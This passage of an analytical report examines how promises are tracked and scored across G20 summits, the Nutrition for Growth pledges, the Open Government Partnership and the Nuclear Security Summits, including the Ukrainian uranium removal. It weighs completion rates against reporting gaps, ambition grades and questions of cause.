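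The lower scores for G20 promises with dates are harder to dismiss, since they appear in both of the larger models. Nutrition pledges with SMART goals show a similar pattern. One possible reason is that a missed deadline is hard to overlook, whereas an analyst can give an undated promise +1 for general activity.

In 2009, G20 leaders promised to phase out fossil fuel subsidies over the "medium term", without giving a year. The Global Governance Program took this to mean five or six years. Until 2014 its analysts could accept gradual progress, but after that they were to give full marks (+1) only to countries that had finished the phase-out or would very soon. A government that cut its subsidies at the same slow pace throughout could therefore fall from +1 to −1.

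However, visibility is probably not the whole explanation, because the G7 group uses the same scoring manual and Rapson and Kirton report no date penalty for the G7.

Leaders may also set dates more often for harder tasks. They are more likely to put a year on halving the digital gender gap than on exchanging good practice. The even larger drop in compliance for promises that mention money fits this explanation, because finding money is hard, but it also fits the visibility explanation, because money is easy to count. Controlling for subject, as the later model does, only partly solves this problem, since promises on the same subject can be easy or hard. Neither model measures a promise's depth in Downs and colleagues' sense.

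Setting a date may also not help, or may even do harm. A distant deadline can give a government an excuse to wait, and a leader may expect to be out of office by then. In Bracht and Nguyen's G20 data, multi-year timetables were associated with lower scores, while deadlines of a year or less made no clear difference. This would fit with governments putting things off, but it could also result from the scoring rule for long promises, because a government that plans to do most of the work in the last year loses marks in the earlier ones.

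Visibility and difficulty seem the more likely explanations, at least for short deadlines, because adding "by December" probably would not by itself make a government much less likely to act. Still, these findings are not evidence that deadlines improve delivery.

To separate the explanations, researchers would need to rate how difficult each promise was before they knew its score. They could also compare promises that leaders made in nearly the same words, once with a date and once without, scoring both versions by the same standard.

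### Would governments have done it anyway?

The scores are more useful for recording what governments did than for explaining why. Even a perfect score would not show that a summit promise changed what a government did. The Global Governance Program does not require analysts to prove that a government acted because of the promise, and a government that fulfils one "by chance" can still get credit. The program also warns that the same promise may appear in a national policy speech or another organisation's decisions. Finding out which one mattered would take detailed research into how each government made its decision.

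Some leaders pay attention to the grades. Rudolph and MacKellar quote Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, telling an audience at the 2015 G7 summit that Germany, "with its 87%, comes off pretty well". But the regressions don't show whether grading makes governments try harder, because they include only promises that the groups scored, with no untracked promises for comparison.

The G7 group's halfway reports could help test whether grading promises improves delivery. Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen found that the average score for the 20 Kananaskis promises rose from 75% in late December 2025 to 80% by June 2026. Governments could see from the halfway report which promises the group was grading, but they had also had five more months to act. Analysts could score 20 similar promises from the 128 the group left out, at the same two dates and with equal effort. If the graded promises improved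 more than the others after the halfway report, the grading would be a plausible reason.

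## Nutrition for Growth

Nutrition for Growth is a series of summits at which governments, aid donors, companies, charities and UN agencies pledge to reduce malnutrition. The summits took place in London in 2013, Milan in 2017, Tokyo in 2021 and Paris in 2025. After the first two, a tracker covered all pledges, even loosely worded ones. Since Tokyo, participants have had to register each pledge on a standard form with fields for an indicator, a target and dates.

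The series is therefore the closest available approximation to a before-and-after test of SMART pledges. The new format made pledges much clearer, but there is little evidence so far that it made those who pledged more likely to follow through.

### The first tracker

In September 2013, three months after co-hosting the London summit, the UK government drafted a plan to track the pledges made there. The plan, *Nutrition for Growth Accountability* (2013), called for pledges to be measurable and time-bound, and for a group of expert agencies to verify the data independently. But it was too late to change the wording of the pledges. The plan also warned that it would be very difficult to tell which investments had caused any progress.

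The Global Nutrition Report, an initiative led by independent nutrition experts, began in 2014 and tracked the pledges through annual surveys in which participants reported their own progress. Some pledges contained several aims, so its staff split the 391 pledges from London and Milan into 456 goals, according to its publication *From promise to action*. An assessment in 2015 and 2016 found that only 29% of the pledges were SMART.

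The survey's response rate fell from 90% in 2014 to 51% in 2017, and stood at 61% in 2020. The Global Nutrition Report attributes this to reporting fatigue, which is plausible because many of the governments also reported each year to Scaling Up Nutrition, a separate international movement. But fatigue should affect the oldest pledges most, and in 2020 participants reported on 69% of the 2013 goals and only 48% of the 2017 ones. The Global Nutrition Report's *The first global accountability framework for nutrition* also suggests that participants reported only if they chose to, because they had never formally registered their pledges.

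### How silence changes the success rate

The 2020 survey covered 383 goals, leaving out 73 that no longer applied. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Status in 2020 | Goals | Share of all goals | Share of goals with a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached | 60 | 16% | 26% |
| On course | 147 | 38% | 63% |
| Off course | 22 | 6% | 9% |
| Not assessable | 5 | 1% | 2% |
| No response | 149 | 39% | – |

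Participants had reached or were on course for 207 of the 383 goals (54%), or 88% of the 234 goals with a survey response. The other 149 had no response, so even if every answer was accurate, the true share could be anywhere from 54%, if none of those goals were going well, to 93%, if all of them were.

The choice matters most for companies' pledges about their own employees, such as supporting breastfeeding at work. Companies reported success or good progress on 31% of all these goals, among the worst results of any group. Counting only the goals they reported on, the figure was 95%.

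Judging by a later survey, the goals without a response in 2020 may have been off course more often than on course. Governments had 63 goals for improving nutrition itself, for example by reducing stunting (children being too short for their age). Between the 2020 survey and August 2021, the number of these goals without a response fell from 27 to 22. The number off course rose from nine to 13, while the number on course rose only from 26 to 27. Some goals could instead have slipped because of the pandemic.

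*Under half of Nutrition for Growth commitments were kept, report finds* (Welsh, 2021) bases its headline on two groups of government goals, of which 42% and 41% were reached or on course. These groups were only part of the total. Both percentages count goals that governments did not report on as failures, and goals that were on course but not yet reached as successes. Participants had reached 16% of all goals by 2020.

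### Why precise goals looked worse

Financial pledges and pledges to improve nutrition itself were the most likely to be SMART, but the least likely to be on course. Among governments, 42% of financial goals and 41% of goals for better nutrition were reached or on course in 2020, compared with 72% of goals to adopt or change a policy. No government reported a policy goal as off course.

This resembles the G20 results, where promises with dates scored lower. The explanation may again be how visible and difficult the promises are, since cutting stunting is harder than drafting a policy.

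However, donors had reached 44% of their financial goals and 25% of their other goals, and charities showed a similar pattern. Donors had only 18 financial goals and charities nine, but the results suggest that owners are more likely to meet a goal when they control the result. A donor can usually keep a promise about its own budget by deciding to, while a poor country's health ministry may depend on tax revenue and foreign aid to keep its promises.

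### How the new system grades a goal

The Global Nutrition Report launched the Nutrition Accountability Framework in September 2021. Japan, which hosted that year's summit, required participants to register their pledges in it and report on them every year. The form asked for 20 pieces of information, since cut to 19, under the five SMART headings:

- Specific: who is making the pledge, what they will do and for whom
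- Measurable: the indicator, its starting value, the target value and how they will collect the data
- Achievable: the total cost, who will pay and how much money they have secured
- Relevant: which global nutrition targets the pledge serves
- Time-bound: the start and end dates

Staff then score each goal from 0 to 5 for how complete and coherent its information is. They check whether anyone could track the goal, which requires a clear description, an indicator, a starting value, a target value and both dates. They also count the items they need to ask the pledger about, treating up to five as minor.

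| Grade | Trackable goals | Untrackable goals |
|---|---|---|
| High | Score of at least 4.5, minor queries | – |
| Upper moderate | Score of 3.5 to 4.5 with minor queries, or at least 4.5 with more | – |
| Lower moderate | Score of 3.5 to 4.5 with more queries | Score of at least 3.5, minor queries |
| Low | Score below 3.5 | All others |

A goal that scores 4.9 but lacks a starting value can therefore be rated no higher than "lower moderate". The rule is sensible because even a detailed description is little use to a reviewer who doesn't know where the pledger started.

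The Global Nutrition Report's *The SMARTness of nutrition commitments* gives model pledges. In one, a government promises to train all of its estimated 30,000 health workers in nutrition by December 2028, with certificates awarded after written exams. It will count the passes every year and has secured 60% of the $300,000 cost. The example resembles the Ministry of Labour's invented pledge to train civil servants, but it names a whole government as the owner instead of a ministry. It also leaves out how many workers have already trained, which goes in a separate part of the registration form, and the promise would be easy to keep if 28,000 already had.

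The grade does not reflect a goal's importance, scale or likely impact, so a trivial promise can get full marks. It therefore does not measure depth in Downs and colleagues' sense.

### From 24% to 72%

The Global Nutrition Report's *Unpacking commitments made to the NAF in the Nutrition Year of Action* gave the first grades, covering 897 goals registered by March 2022. It rated 24% of the goals high in "SMARTness", 16% upper moderate, 31% lower moderate and 30% low. Reviewers could track 42% of the goals. The drop from the earlier figure of 29% to 24% does not show that pledges had become less SMART, because the two assessments used different criteria.

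Nearly all participants gave dates on the form, but many goals lacked a clear indicator or starting value, and about two-thirds of pledges did not state a cost. Most participants who left out the cost had not estimated it, and the rest would not disclose it.

Staff then wrote to participants to fill the gaps. By the next survey, 62% of the Tokyo-era goals had a high grade, so the improvement seems to have come largely from this correspondence. The organisation calls the process "verification", but staff only clarify a pledge with whoever made it and do not check it against other sources.

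The Paris pledges did better still. The Global Nutrition Report's *Statement Annex* (2026) counts 587 pledges from 178 participants, with 72% graded high and 3% low. Staff had fully verified 60% of them by March 2026. Six months earlier, the share was 46%, according to Nutrition for Growth's *N4G Summit 2025 Statement Annex* (2025). More than 90% of the verified pledges had a high grade. These figures leave out promises that participants announced but never registered, some of which may have been vague.

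### The first progress survey

Participants were supposed to start reporting on their Tokyo pledges in 2023, but the first survey did not open until April 2024. The Global Nutrition Report's *Progress Towards the Global Nutrition Targets* reports that staff sent six mass emails to 202 organisations and extended the deadline from four weeks to 12. Even so, 14% of the organisations never opened an email.

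Participants reported on 476 of the 922 goals. Staff could assess 352 of these, and found that participants had reached 103 and were on course for 119.

| | 2020 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Goals with a response | 61% | 52% |
| Reached or on course, of all goals | 54% | 24% |
| Reached or on course, of goals with a response | 88% | 47% |
| Reached or on course, of assessable goals | 90% | 63% |

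The Global Nutrition Report leads with the 63%. On every measure, though, the results were worse than in 2020.

That does not mean participants delivered less. Most of the goals in the 2020 survey were seven years old, while the Tokyo goals were less than three. The new rules for numerical goals are also strict. Staff draw a straight line from the starting value to the target, and a goal counts as on course only if progress is on or almost on that line. If a country promises to raise the share of babies fed only breast milk from 15% in 2022 to 25% in 2030, the share should be 17.5% in 2024, and 17% would count as off course. Household surveys can rarely measure such a small difference, and a new programme may take years to have any effect.

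The fall in reporting is harder to explain away. It happened in every large group except companies.

| Share of goals with a response | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments, on their own countries | 66% | 37% |
| Donors | 79% | 70% |
| Charities and other civil society groups | 80% | 64% |
| UN agencies | 100% | 61% |
| Companies | 33% | 78% |

Governments made more than half of the goals, so their failure to respond to the survey did the most damage. The Global Nutrition Report suggests that high staff turnover or weak internal accountability may be the cause. If so, naming a government as the owner is not enough, because the official who filled in the form may have left. PATH (2023), a global health organisation, also took over the tracker from Development Initiatives between the registration of the pledges and the survey, and some contacts may have been lost in the handover.

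Participants in poorer countries had trouble measuring their indicators even when they replied. Staff could assess 86% of the goals that participants in high-income countries reported on, but only 49% of those from low-income countries. Measuring progress towards goals for better nutrition itself often requires large, expensive household surveys. Participants could show that they had reached, or were on course to reach, only 18 of 244 such goals.

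### Did the SMART goals do better?

Within the 2024 survey, one can compare goals graded high with the rest.

| | Graded high | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | 571 | 351 |
| With a response | 63% | 34% |
| Assessable, of those with a response | 80% | 56% |
| Reached or on course, of those assessable | 64% | 61% |

The first two differences are large. Participants reported on SMART goals nearly twice as often, and staff were much more likely to be able to judge the result when they did. The last difference, in delivery, is small enough to be due to chance.

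The tracker's managers are more positive. Hubbell Melgarejo (2025), writing as the tracker's programme director in *From pledges to progress*, said that SMART pledges with clear indicators "are more likely to show positive progress". If goals that received no reply or could not be assessed count as failures, participants succeeded with 32% of the SMART goals and 12% of the others. But most of that gap comes from who replied and with what data, which affect whether progress can be shown.

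Even the gap in reporting may not be due to the SMART format. Many goals got a high grade because the participant had answered the staff's questions about them. An organisation that answers those questions will probably also report when asked, whatever the format of its pledge. To find out whether the format itself helps, the tracker's staff would have to offer help with wording to some participants at random.

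### What else changed between the two periods

The pandemic disrupted both periods. It struck when many of the London goals were close to their deadlines. In the 2021 survey, governments said it had severely or highly affected 26 of the 60 unfinished goals for which they answered the question. The Tokyo pledges came after the pandemic had begun, so participants could allow for it in their plans, and they designed about a quarter of the pledges as a response to it.

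The participants were different too. Companies made 31% of the goals in London, 11% in Tokyo and only 2% of the pledges in Paris. Stricter forms may have deterred some companies, which is one way tracking can backfire. But the Global Nutrition Report's *About the Nutrition Accountability Framework* explains that the French organisers also had rules about who could take part, including a limit on the share of a company's sales that came from unhealthy food. Either way, the companies that remained were probably keener than average, which may be why their response rate rose so sharply.

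Both surveys also relied on participants' own reports. Staff now calculate each goal's status from the figures, which leaves less room for optimism, but participants still supply those figures. Unlike the Open Government Partnership, which uses independent reviewers, the tracker has nobody to check whether a ministry trained its health workers. Neither period included a comparison group of similar, untracked pledges, so the surveys cannot show whether tracking made a difference.

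### After Paris

A well-formed pledge can still lack funding. In the Global Nutrition Report's *Alignment of Nutrition for Growth commitments with food systems frameworks*, more than half of the government pledges from Paris had one of the top two grades, but few had secured funding: none of those on food systems alone, 4.6% of those on health systems alone and 8.2% of those on both. Some governments may have had money that they could not disclose. According to the chapter, better design alone is not enough to improve nutrition.

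The tracker also needs money. The Global Nutrition Report's *Integrating food and health systems for climate-resilient nutrition* (2026) lists Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, Britain and the European Commission as funders. Britain has its own pledges on the tracker, although the funders have no say in the analysis. The Global Nutrition Report was still publishing in November 2026, when its home page carried a warning about cuts to nutrition funding. It took staff time to raise the grades and chase replies, so a smaller budget would probably mean more vague pledges and fewer replies. The tracker now asks for progress reports "periodically" instead of every year.

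Countries may take over some of the follow-up themselves. Ethiopia's health ministry brought officials, charities and researchers together to design a national system for tracking the country's 15 Paris pledges, according to GAIN's *Turning Commitments into Action*. Hubbell Melgarejo reports an earlier example from Peru, where campaigners persuaded presidential candidates in 2005 to promise a 5% cut in child malnutrition, and the winner's government achieved it. The government might have done so without the campaign, but Peruvian voters could punish a broken promise more easily than an international survey team could.

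## The Open Government Partnership

Eight governments launched the Open Government Partnership (OGP) in 2011. Unlike the nutrition tracker, it has independent reviewers. Its members promise to make government more open, for example by publishing budgets and contracts or giving citizens a say in public services. By 2021 it had 78 member countries and 76 local governments, which together had made more than 4,500 pledges.

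A national government usually writes a new action plan every two years and is supposed to write it with campaign groups and the public. For each pledge, the plan should set milestones and name the agency that will carry it out. A lead office coordinates the whole plan. The government should also hold a regular forum with civil society groups, post evidence of progress online and explain what it did with the public's suggestions. If a government breaks the minimum rules for two plans in a row, the partnership places it under review. It can lose its active status after a further failure.

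### Three grades for each pledge

The partnership's review body, the Independent Reporting Mechanism, grades each pledge separately on ambition, completion and early results. Its grading scales have changed over the years.

| Grade | Older scale | Scale in the latest American review |
|---|---|---|
| Ambition | None, minor, moderate, transformative | Unclear, modest, substantial |
| Completion | Not started, limited, substantial, complete | The same, plus "no evidence available" |
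| Early results | No change, marginal, major, outstanding | No notable results, moderate, significant |

Reviewers grade ambition from the wording of the pledge, before the government has carried it out. On the older scale, they identified the problem, established how things stood at the start and judged how much the pledge would change if the government kept it. The partnership added this grade because more than half of the pledges in the first round of plans would have made little difference. Many were for website redesigns, and governments had finished some before the plan began. The partnership later added the grade for early results because a list of finished milestones did not show whether officials had changed how they worked.

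The extra completion grade is sensible because it separates missing evidence from proven failure, which the Toronto scores for the G20 do not do.

A panel of international experts oversees the reviewers' methods. But the partnership's steering committee, which includes governments, endorses the charter that sets out their duties, so they are more independent of any single government than of the partnership.

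### A pledge on freedom of information

One of the 36 pledges in the American plan for 2022–2024 concerned the Freedom of Information Act, under which agencies receive more than 800,000 records requests a year. The Independent Reporting Mechanism's *Results Report* (2025) tracks this pledge from the original promise to the grade it received. The government promised to update a toolkit that agencies use to assess how they handle requests, convene a working group to develop shared standards, and build a tool to help people find records or the right agency to ask. The Justice Department's Office of Information Policy owned the pledge.

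| Part of the pledge | What happened by December 2024 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Toolkit | A new version came out in March 2023, with added modules on appeals and on publishing records without a request | Complete |
| Search tool | The office launched it in October 2023 | Complete |
| Shared standards | The working group published a draft for comment, but no final version | Substantially complete |

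The statuses come from the government's own tracker. The reviewers accepted that the standards were unfinished and graded the early results of the whole pledge "moderate" because the toolkit and search tool had improved access to information. By March 2025 people had made nearly 200,000 queries with the search tool, but this figure doesn't measure how many found what they wanted.

To get the top grade of "significant", a change must also seem likely to last. The reviewers wrote in 2025, after news reports that agencies had dismissed staff who handle information requests, so they would have found that grade hard to justify.

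"Substantially complete" can also overstate what a government has delivered. In December 2024 the office expected to publish the standards "in the coming months", but it had not done so by June 2025, so agencies still had only a draft to follow.

### Promises the government had already made to itself

The American government completed or substantially completed 31 of its 36 pledges (86%). Twenty-two had moderate early results, and none had significant ones. According to the Independent Reporting Mechanism, completion was high partly because many pledges repeated the administration's existing priorities, legal duties or work in progress.

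One pledge was to create a standard way for researchers to apply for confidential government data. A 2018 law already required this, and the government had finished the work before it adopted the plan. The pledge still counts as "complete", although the reviewers gave it no credit for early results. Another pledge was to revise the standards for collecting data on race and ethnicity. That work had also begun before the plan, but the pledge received "complete" for completion and "moderate" for early results. The grade for early results can therefore include changes that would have happened without the pledge.

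Daniel Schuman, who co-chaired a committee advising the government on its next plan, wrote in a mailing-list post that the objectives were largely "the completion of tasks the government had already set for itself" (Schuman, 2025, *United States' 2022-2024 Results Report*). He thinks this undermined the partnership's purpose. Other campaigners, who had taken part mainly through online forms and virtual listening sessions, told the reviewers that officials had left out or weakened their proposals.

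The General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that later oversaw the plan, admitted that the process "fell short", but said that the government had drawn on wider public consultations, one of which received more than 700 responses. The reviewers found that the government had not met the minimum standard for dialogue when it wrote the plan. The government faced no penalty because the standard was new and members had a two-year grace period.

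The same thing had happened with the previous plan. The Independent Reporting Mechanism's *Results Report* for 2019–2022 found that the United States had completed more of that plan than of earlier ones, but had achieved fewer substantial results because the pledges were less ambitious.

### Ten years of plans

The American completion rate is well above the partnership's average. *OGP Vital Signs* (Falla Lopez, 2021), a study by the partnership's own staff, covers nearly 200 national plans from 2012 to 2020. Governments had completed or substantially completed about two-thirds of their pledges by the end of each two-year plan, a share that had barely changed since reviewers began recording it. About one pledge in five had "major" or "outstanding" early results. In the latest graded round, only about 1% of pledges had outstanding results.

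Falla Lopez then used regression to look for features of a plan associated with better grades, controlling for factors including region, political corruption and OECD membership. The regression covered up to 174 plans from 74 countries, most of them from 2014 to 2019. The table shows the differences in percentage points where the study states them.

| Feature of the plan | Pledges at least substantially completed | Pledges with strong early results |
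|---|---|---|
| Regular forum with civil society | 10 points higher | 5 points higher |
| All pledges ambitious, compared with none | No clear difference | About 30 points higher |
| All pledges completed, compared with none | – | 22 points higher |
| Lead office changed during the plan | No clear difference | Lower |
| Head of government's office helped write the plan | Lower, on weak evidence | No clear difference |
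| Government changed during the plan | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The largest gap in completion was between richer and poorer countries. Other things being equal, the model predicts a completion rate nearly 35 percentage points higher for a European member of the OECD than for an African country outside the OECD. *OGP Works*, the Open Government Partnership's summary of the findings, describes this as the gap between the highest- and lowest-income members, but the model used region and OECD membership as rough substitutes for income.

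Earlier research by the partnership found that a lack of money and technical skill was the main obstacle to keeping pledges. Better indicators do not solve that problem. Ranking countries by completion rate would partly rank them by wealth, and would not show that African governments had set themselves harder tasks. Reviewers rated 60% of the pledges in the average African plan as ambitious, compared with 43% in Europe. Part of that difference may reflect lower starting points, since the same reform counts as more ambitious in a country that has further to go.

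The findings on civil society involvement are the most encouraging for advocates of tracking. Governments completed more of their pledges where a forum met regularly. The difference was 10 points, or 14 when Falla Lopez counted only fully completed pledges. Strong early results were also more common when officials responded to civil society's suggestions while carrying out the plan, even among plans with similar completion rates. Civil society involvement might help because a campaign group that meets the responsible officials every quarter can ask why a milestone is late.

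But a government that holds the meetings may simply care more about the plan. Falla Lopez tried to allow for this by including whether a country sat on the steering committee and whether it had given the partnership money, but these are crude measures of enthusiasm. Falla Lopez states that the study does not assess cause, yet concludes that the research "validates the OGP model", which a set of correlations cannot do.

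### Ambition and completion

Falla Lopez found no clear sign that governments that promise more deliver a smaller share of their pledges. More ambitious plans had slightly higher completion rates when substantially completed pledges counted as complete, and slightly lower rates when only fully completed ones did. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Falla Lopez takes this to mean that governments can aim higher without fear of worse completion grades, which is probably too optimistic. More capable governments may both promise and deliver more, which could hide the extra difficulty of ambitious pledges. The study compared whole plans, so it could not test whether the ambitious pledges within a plan failed more often than the easy ones.

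Ambition was much more strongly associated with early results than completion was. This partly follows from how the grades are defined, because a pledge that would change little even if the government kept it can hardly produce a major change. The association is still a good reason not to judge a plan by its completion rate alone.

Pledges became easier to check but not more ambitious. In the later plans, reviewers could verify 96% of pledges, up from earlier plans, but rated only about 7% as potentially transformative. The share rated at least moderately ambitious fell from 55% to 41% over a few years, although the drop could be due to chance.

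Of the measures in these tracking systems, the ambition grade comes closest to measuring depth as Downs and colleagues define it. But it compares a pledge with current practice, not with what the government would have done anyway, so a government can get a high grade for a large reform it has already decided on. In the American plan, reviewers saw substantial potential in a pledge to open up publicly funded research, but four months before the government submitted the plan, a White House directive had already ordered agencies to do much of this.

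### Do members do better than non-members?

Falla Lopez also compared OGP members with other countries, using scores from outside organisations. In 2013 no country required all companies to record who ultimately owns or controls them. By 2020 just over 60% of OGP countries did, compared with just over 35% of other countries. But EU law requires its member states to make progress on this, and many of them belong to OGP. Within the partnership, countries that had made a pledge on company ownership improved only slightly more than those that hadn't, and the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests the pledges explain little of the gap.

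The other comparisons are even weaker. OGP countries gained 24 points on a 100-point scale for publishing data on government contracts, against 17 for non-members, but the sample included only six non-members. On budget transparency, the typical member improved more than the typical non-member. But the average improvement was larger among non-members because a few countries with very low scores, such as Benin and Fiji, made big gains.

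Countries must meet certain standards of openness before they can join the partnership, so members and non-members differ from the start. Park and Kim later dealt with this better by using a fixed-effects model, which in effect compares each country with itself before and after joining. They found that joining had no direct effect on corruption or government effectiveness, although legal and economic conditions may influence whether joining helps.

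This is the best available test of membership, but it is a demanding one, because a search tool for public records could work very well without affecting a country's corruption score. The study also tests joining, planning and review together, so it cannot isolate the effect of tracking.

In a smaller comparison, the partnership's staff found that governments had completed similar shares of the pledges in their OGP action plans and the pledges they made at a 2016 anti-corruption summit in London. If the two sets of pledges were equally difficult, putting a pledge into an action plan did little to raise delivery. Nobody has established that they were.

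### Does a named owner help?

*Vital Signs* cannot settle this question for individual pledges because it examined only the lead office that coordinates the plan. It did not compare pledges that had a responsible agency with those that lacked one.

When the lead office changed during a plan, fewer pledges had strong early results, but governments completed about as many. Falla Lopez finds this hard to explain, since one would expect disruption to delay the work itself. One possible explanation is that new coordinators might struggle to get other departments to use what an agency had produced. The result could also be due to chance, because it is barely statistically significant in one version of the model and falls short in another. In the partnership's early years, about half the countries changed their lead office during a plan, compared with one in five by 2019. Completion rates stayed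 flat over roughly the same period, which fits the finding that keeping the same lead office has little to do with completion.

A more powerful owner does not necessarily improve delivery. Plans that the president's or prime minister's office helped write had somewhat lower completion rates, possibly because such offices are more exposed to political change than a finance or planning ministry.

The American plan shows what can happen when individual pledges have no clear owner. The White House oversaw the plan until September 2023, when a new secretariat at the GSA took over with a budget of $1 million a year. Staff there divided the pledges into 70 smaller tasks and found they had contacts for very few. They had to track down the responsible officials and, in many cases, explain which pledges they were supposed to be keeping. After that, they asked for updates every six months.

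Secretariat officials told the reviewers that regular contact had made the pledges more successful, and agencies praised the clearer deadlines and expectations. Yet the government had completed a similar share of its previous plan without a secretariat. Finding the owners made the pledges much easier to follow, but there is no good evidence that it helped the government deliver more of them. The Independent Reporting Mechanism recommends choosing owners while the plan is still being written, which would have saved the secretariat months of work.

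### When the government changes

The plan ended in December 2024, a few weeks before President Trump returned to office. Many of the officials involved had left or were waiting for new instructions. The new administration then reversed some of what they had done:

- It revoked the executive order behind a pledge on data about under-represented groups on its first day.
- It revoked another order under which agencies published climate and energy plans, and by June 2025 their scorecards had disappeared from the government's website.
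- It disbanded the advisory committee that Schuman co-chaired in February 2025.
- A website that had collected more than 20 agencies' plans for opening up research was unavailable by June.

The secretariat did not last either. Schuman describes it and the committee as "abolished or effectively disbanded".

The freedom of information search tool survived, and the Justice Department upgraded it in March 2025. An act of Congress gave the tool's owner a continuing duty, whereas a new president can cancel an executive order with a signature. One surviving tool is weak evidence that legislation protects commitments, but the reviewers also blame the reversals on a lack of strong legal safeguards.

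When an official leaves, a successor may not know about the pledge, and a written record with a named office can fix that. If a new government no longer wants the pledge, though, the owner may still be there but will have different orders. Changes of government made no clear difference across the 174 plans, so the American reversals may be unusual, but they still show the risk of relying on an owner's goodwill.

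None of this alters the count of 31 out of 36, because the grades cover only the two years of the plan. That cutoff can also leave out later successes. Nigeria promised a register of companies' real owners in its 2017–2019 plan but passed the necessary law only in 2020. Falla Lopez expected such late successes to far outnumber reversals. A tracker could test this by checking the same pledges again a few years later.

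Eleven American groups complained to the partnership in March 2025, and its inquiry was still open that October. Alexander Howard, a campaigner who replied to Schuman's post, wrote in December 2025 that the administration had held no public meetings and done nothing towards a new plan. E Pluribus Unum's *Coalition asks Open Government Partnership to place the U.S. government under review*, a critical blog post, says the GSA's website still referred to a "current plan".

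## The Nuclear Security Summits

At the Nuclear Security Summits, a president or prime minister usually owned each pledge, announced it to other leaders and could expect to face them again two years later. The summits took place in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. By the second summit, governments had completed about 80% of their first pledges, but some had finished the work before they pledged, and others had help from American money and technicians.

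President Obama proposed the summits in 2009 to keep terrorists from getting highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Every nuclear weapon needs one of these materials, and probably only a state can make them. But Laura Holgate, who led the American preparations for the summits, writes that building a crude bomb from stolen material is "not too difficult" (in Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018, *The Nuclear Security Summits*). At one point more than 50 countries had such material, often without adequate security. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance* notes that the summits covered civilian stocks, such as fuel for research reactors, but not military ones.

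### House gifts and gift baskets

Each summit produced a communiqué that every participant had to accept and that contained escape clauses such as "as appropriate" and "as soon as possible". The American hosts therefore also encouraged leaders to bring "house gifts", meaning specific actions that their countries would take or had recently completed. Belgium, for example, promised $300,000 to a nuclear security fund at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

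In Seoul, groups of countries also began to offer "gift baskets", which were joint pledges on subjects such as smuggling or the security of nuclear information. Any participant could start one, and countries that disliked it could stay out, so the wording did not need everyone's agreement. There were 13 gift baskets in 2012 and 14 in 2014.

Before the Seoul summit, governments rejected a standard reporting template and resisted any requirement to report on non-binding promises. Many regarded secrecy as part of good security. Yet 50 of the 53 participants published progress reports in 2012, according to *The Nuclear Security Summit* (Cann, Davenport and Williams, 2013). Only Egypt published no report in either 2012 or 2014. The reports varied in quality and structure, which made countries hard to compare.

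### How many pledges governments kept

Two American non-profits, the Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security, published six assessments during the summit series. The most useful for measuring delivery is *The Nuclear Security Summit* (Cann, Davenport and Balza, 2012), which lists the 2010 house gifts by country and marks each as completed or in progress. The table also includes earlier and later counts, among them the first-year figure from the Arms Control Association's *Report on Status of NSS Commitments* (2011) and a count by the White House (2016).

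| Pledges counted | Completed by | Share completed | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 summit | April 2011 | About 60% | The two non-profits |
| 2010 summit, 67 pledges | February 2012 | About 80%, with 16% in progress | The two non-profits |
| 2010 summit, 60 pledges | Seoul summit, March 2012 | Over 90% | The two non-profits, in 2016 |
| First three summits, over 260 pledges | March 2016 | Over three-quarters | US government |

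The 90% figure comes from the last assessment, *The Nuclear Security Summit* (Cann, Davenport and Parker, 2016). Since 80% of 67 and 90% of 60 are both about 54 pledges, the apparent late surge may be due entirely to the different totals. The 80% figure is safer to use because readers can check it against the list.

No similar list exists for later summits. Leaders made about 100 national pledges in Seoul, but from 2013 the assessments recorded what each country had done instead of scoring each pledge. The only remaining figure is the White House's, which combines the three summits and comes from the government that started them.

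Later totals are even less useful for calculating a delivery rate. Kutchesfahani and colleagues count more than 935 "commitments" over the four summits, drawn from progress reports and leaders' statements. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation called them "actions" when it announced the study. If the total includes things governments had already done, it can't be used to calculate what share of their commitments they delivered.

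The assessors were also generous at times. They credited all six countries that had promised money to the IAEA fund, although the IAEA's reports listed the contributors but not how much each had paid. They counted Norway's pledge of $3.3 million over four years as fulfilled after less than two. China fulfilled its promise to announce cooperation on a training centre by signing a memorandum with the United States, before construction had begun.

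### Ukraine's uranium

Ukraine's pledge, which President Viktor Yanukovych made at the first summit, was much easier to judge because it depended on whether uranium left the country. The table compares the pledge's wording in the White House's *Joint Statement by President Obama and President Yanukovych* with what happened.

| Part of the pledge | Wording in April 2010 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Ukraine, with American money and technical help | Ukraine, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked together |
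| Interim target | "A substantial part" of the stock in 2010 | 107 kg, or 46% of the eventual total |
| Deadline | The next summit, which opened on 26 March 2012 | The last shipment crossed the border on 25 March |
| Quantity | "All", with no figure | 234 kg |
| Confirmation | None specified | Announcements by the governments involved |

The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2012) reports that 56 kg of used reactor fuel left a research institute in Kyiv in May 2010. Three shipments of unused fuel followed that December, with 16 kg from Kharkiv, 25 kg from Sevastopol and 10 kg from Kyiv. The remaining 128 kg left from two sites by March 2012. All of it went to Russia to be diluted into uranium that cannot be used in a weapon.

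A pledge to remove "all" of a material needs an inventory first, and Ukraine's pledge gave no quantity. When Ukraine made it, Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Opposition Slams Yanukovych for Promising to Renounce Highly Enriched Uranium* put the stock at about 90 kg. A tracker using that figure would have concluded by the end of 2010 that Ukraine had finished early, when more than half of the uranium was still there.

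The evidence that Ukraine removed its HEU was good but not fully independent. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Ukraine removed all HEU from its territory* (2012), a record by outside experts, takes the date of the last border crossing from an American official quoted by Reuters. Still, Russia received the material and the IAEA took part in the operation, so Ukraine and the United States could hardly have invented the shipments. It is harder to prove that no HEU remained in the country than to prove that the shipments left.

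The removal probably did some good, because the 25 kg at Sevastopol, in Crimea, had been gone for more than three years when Russia seized the peninsula in 2014.

### Plans that existed before the pledges

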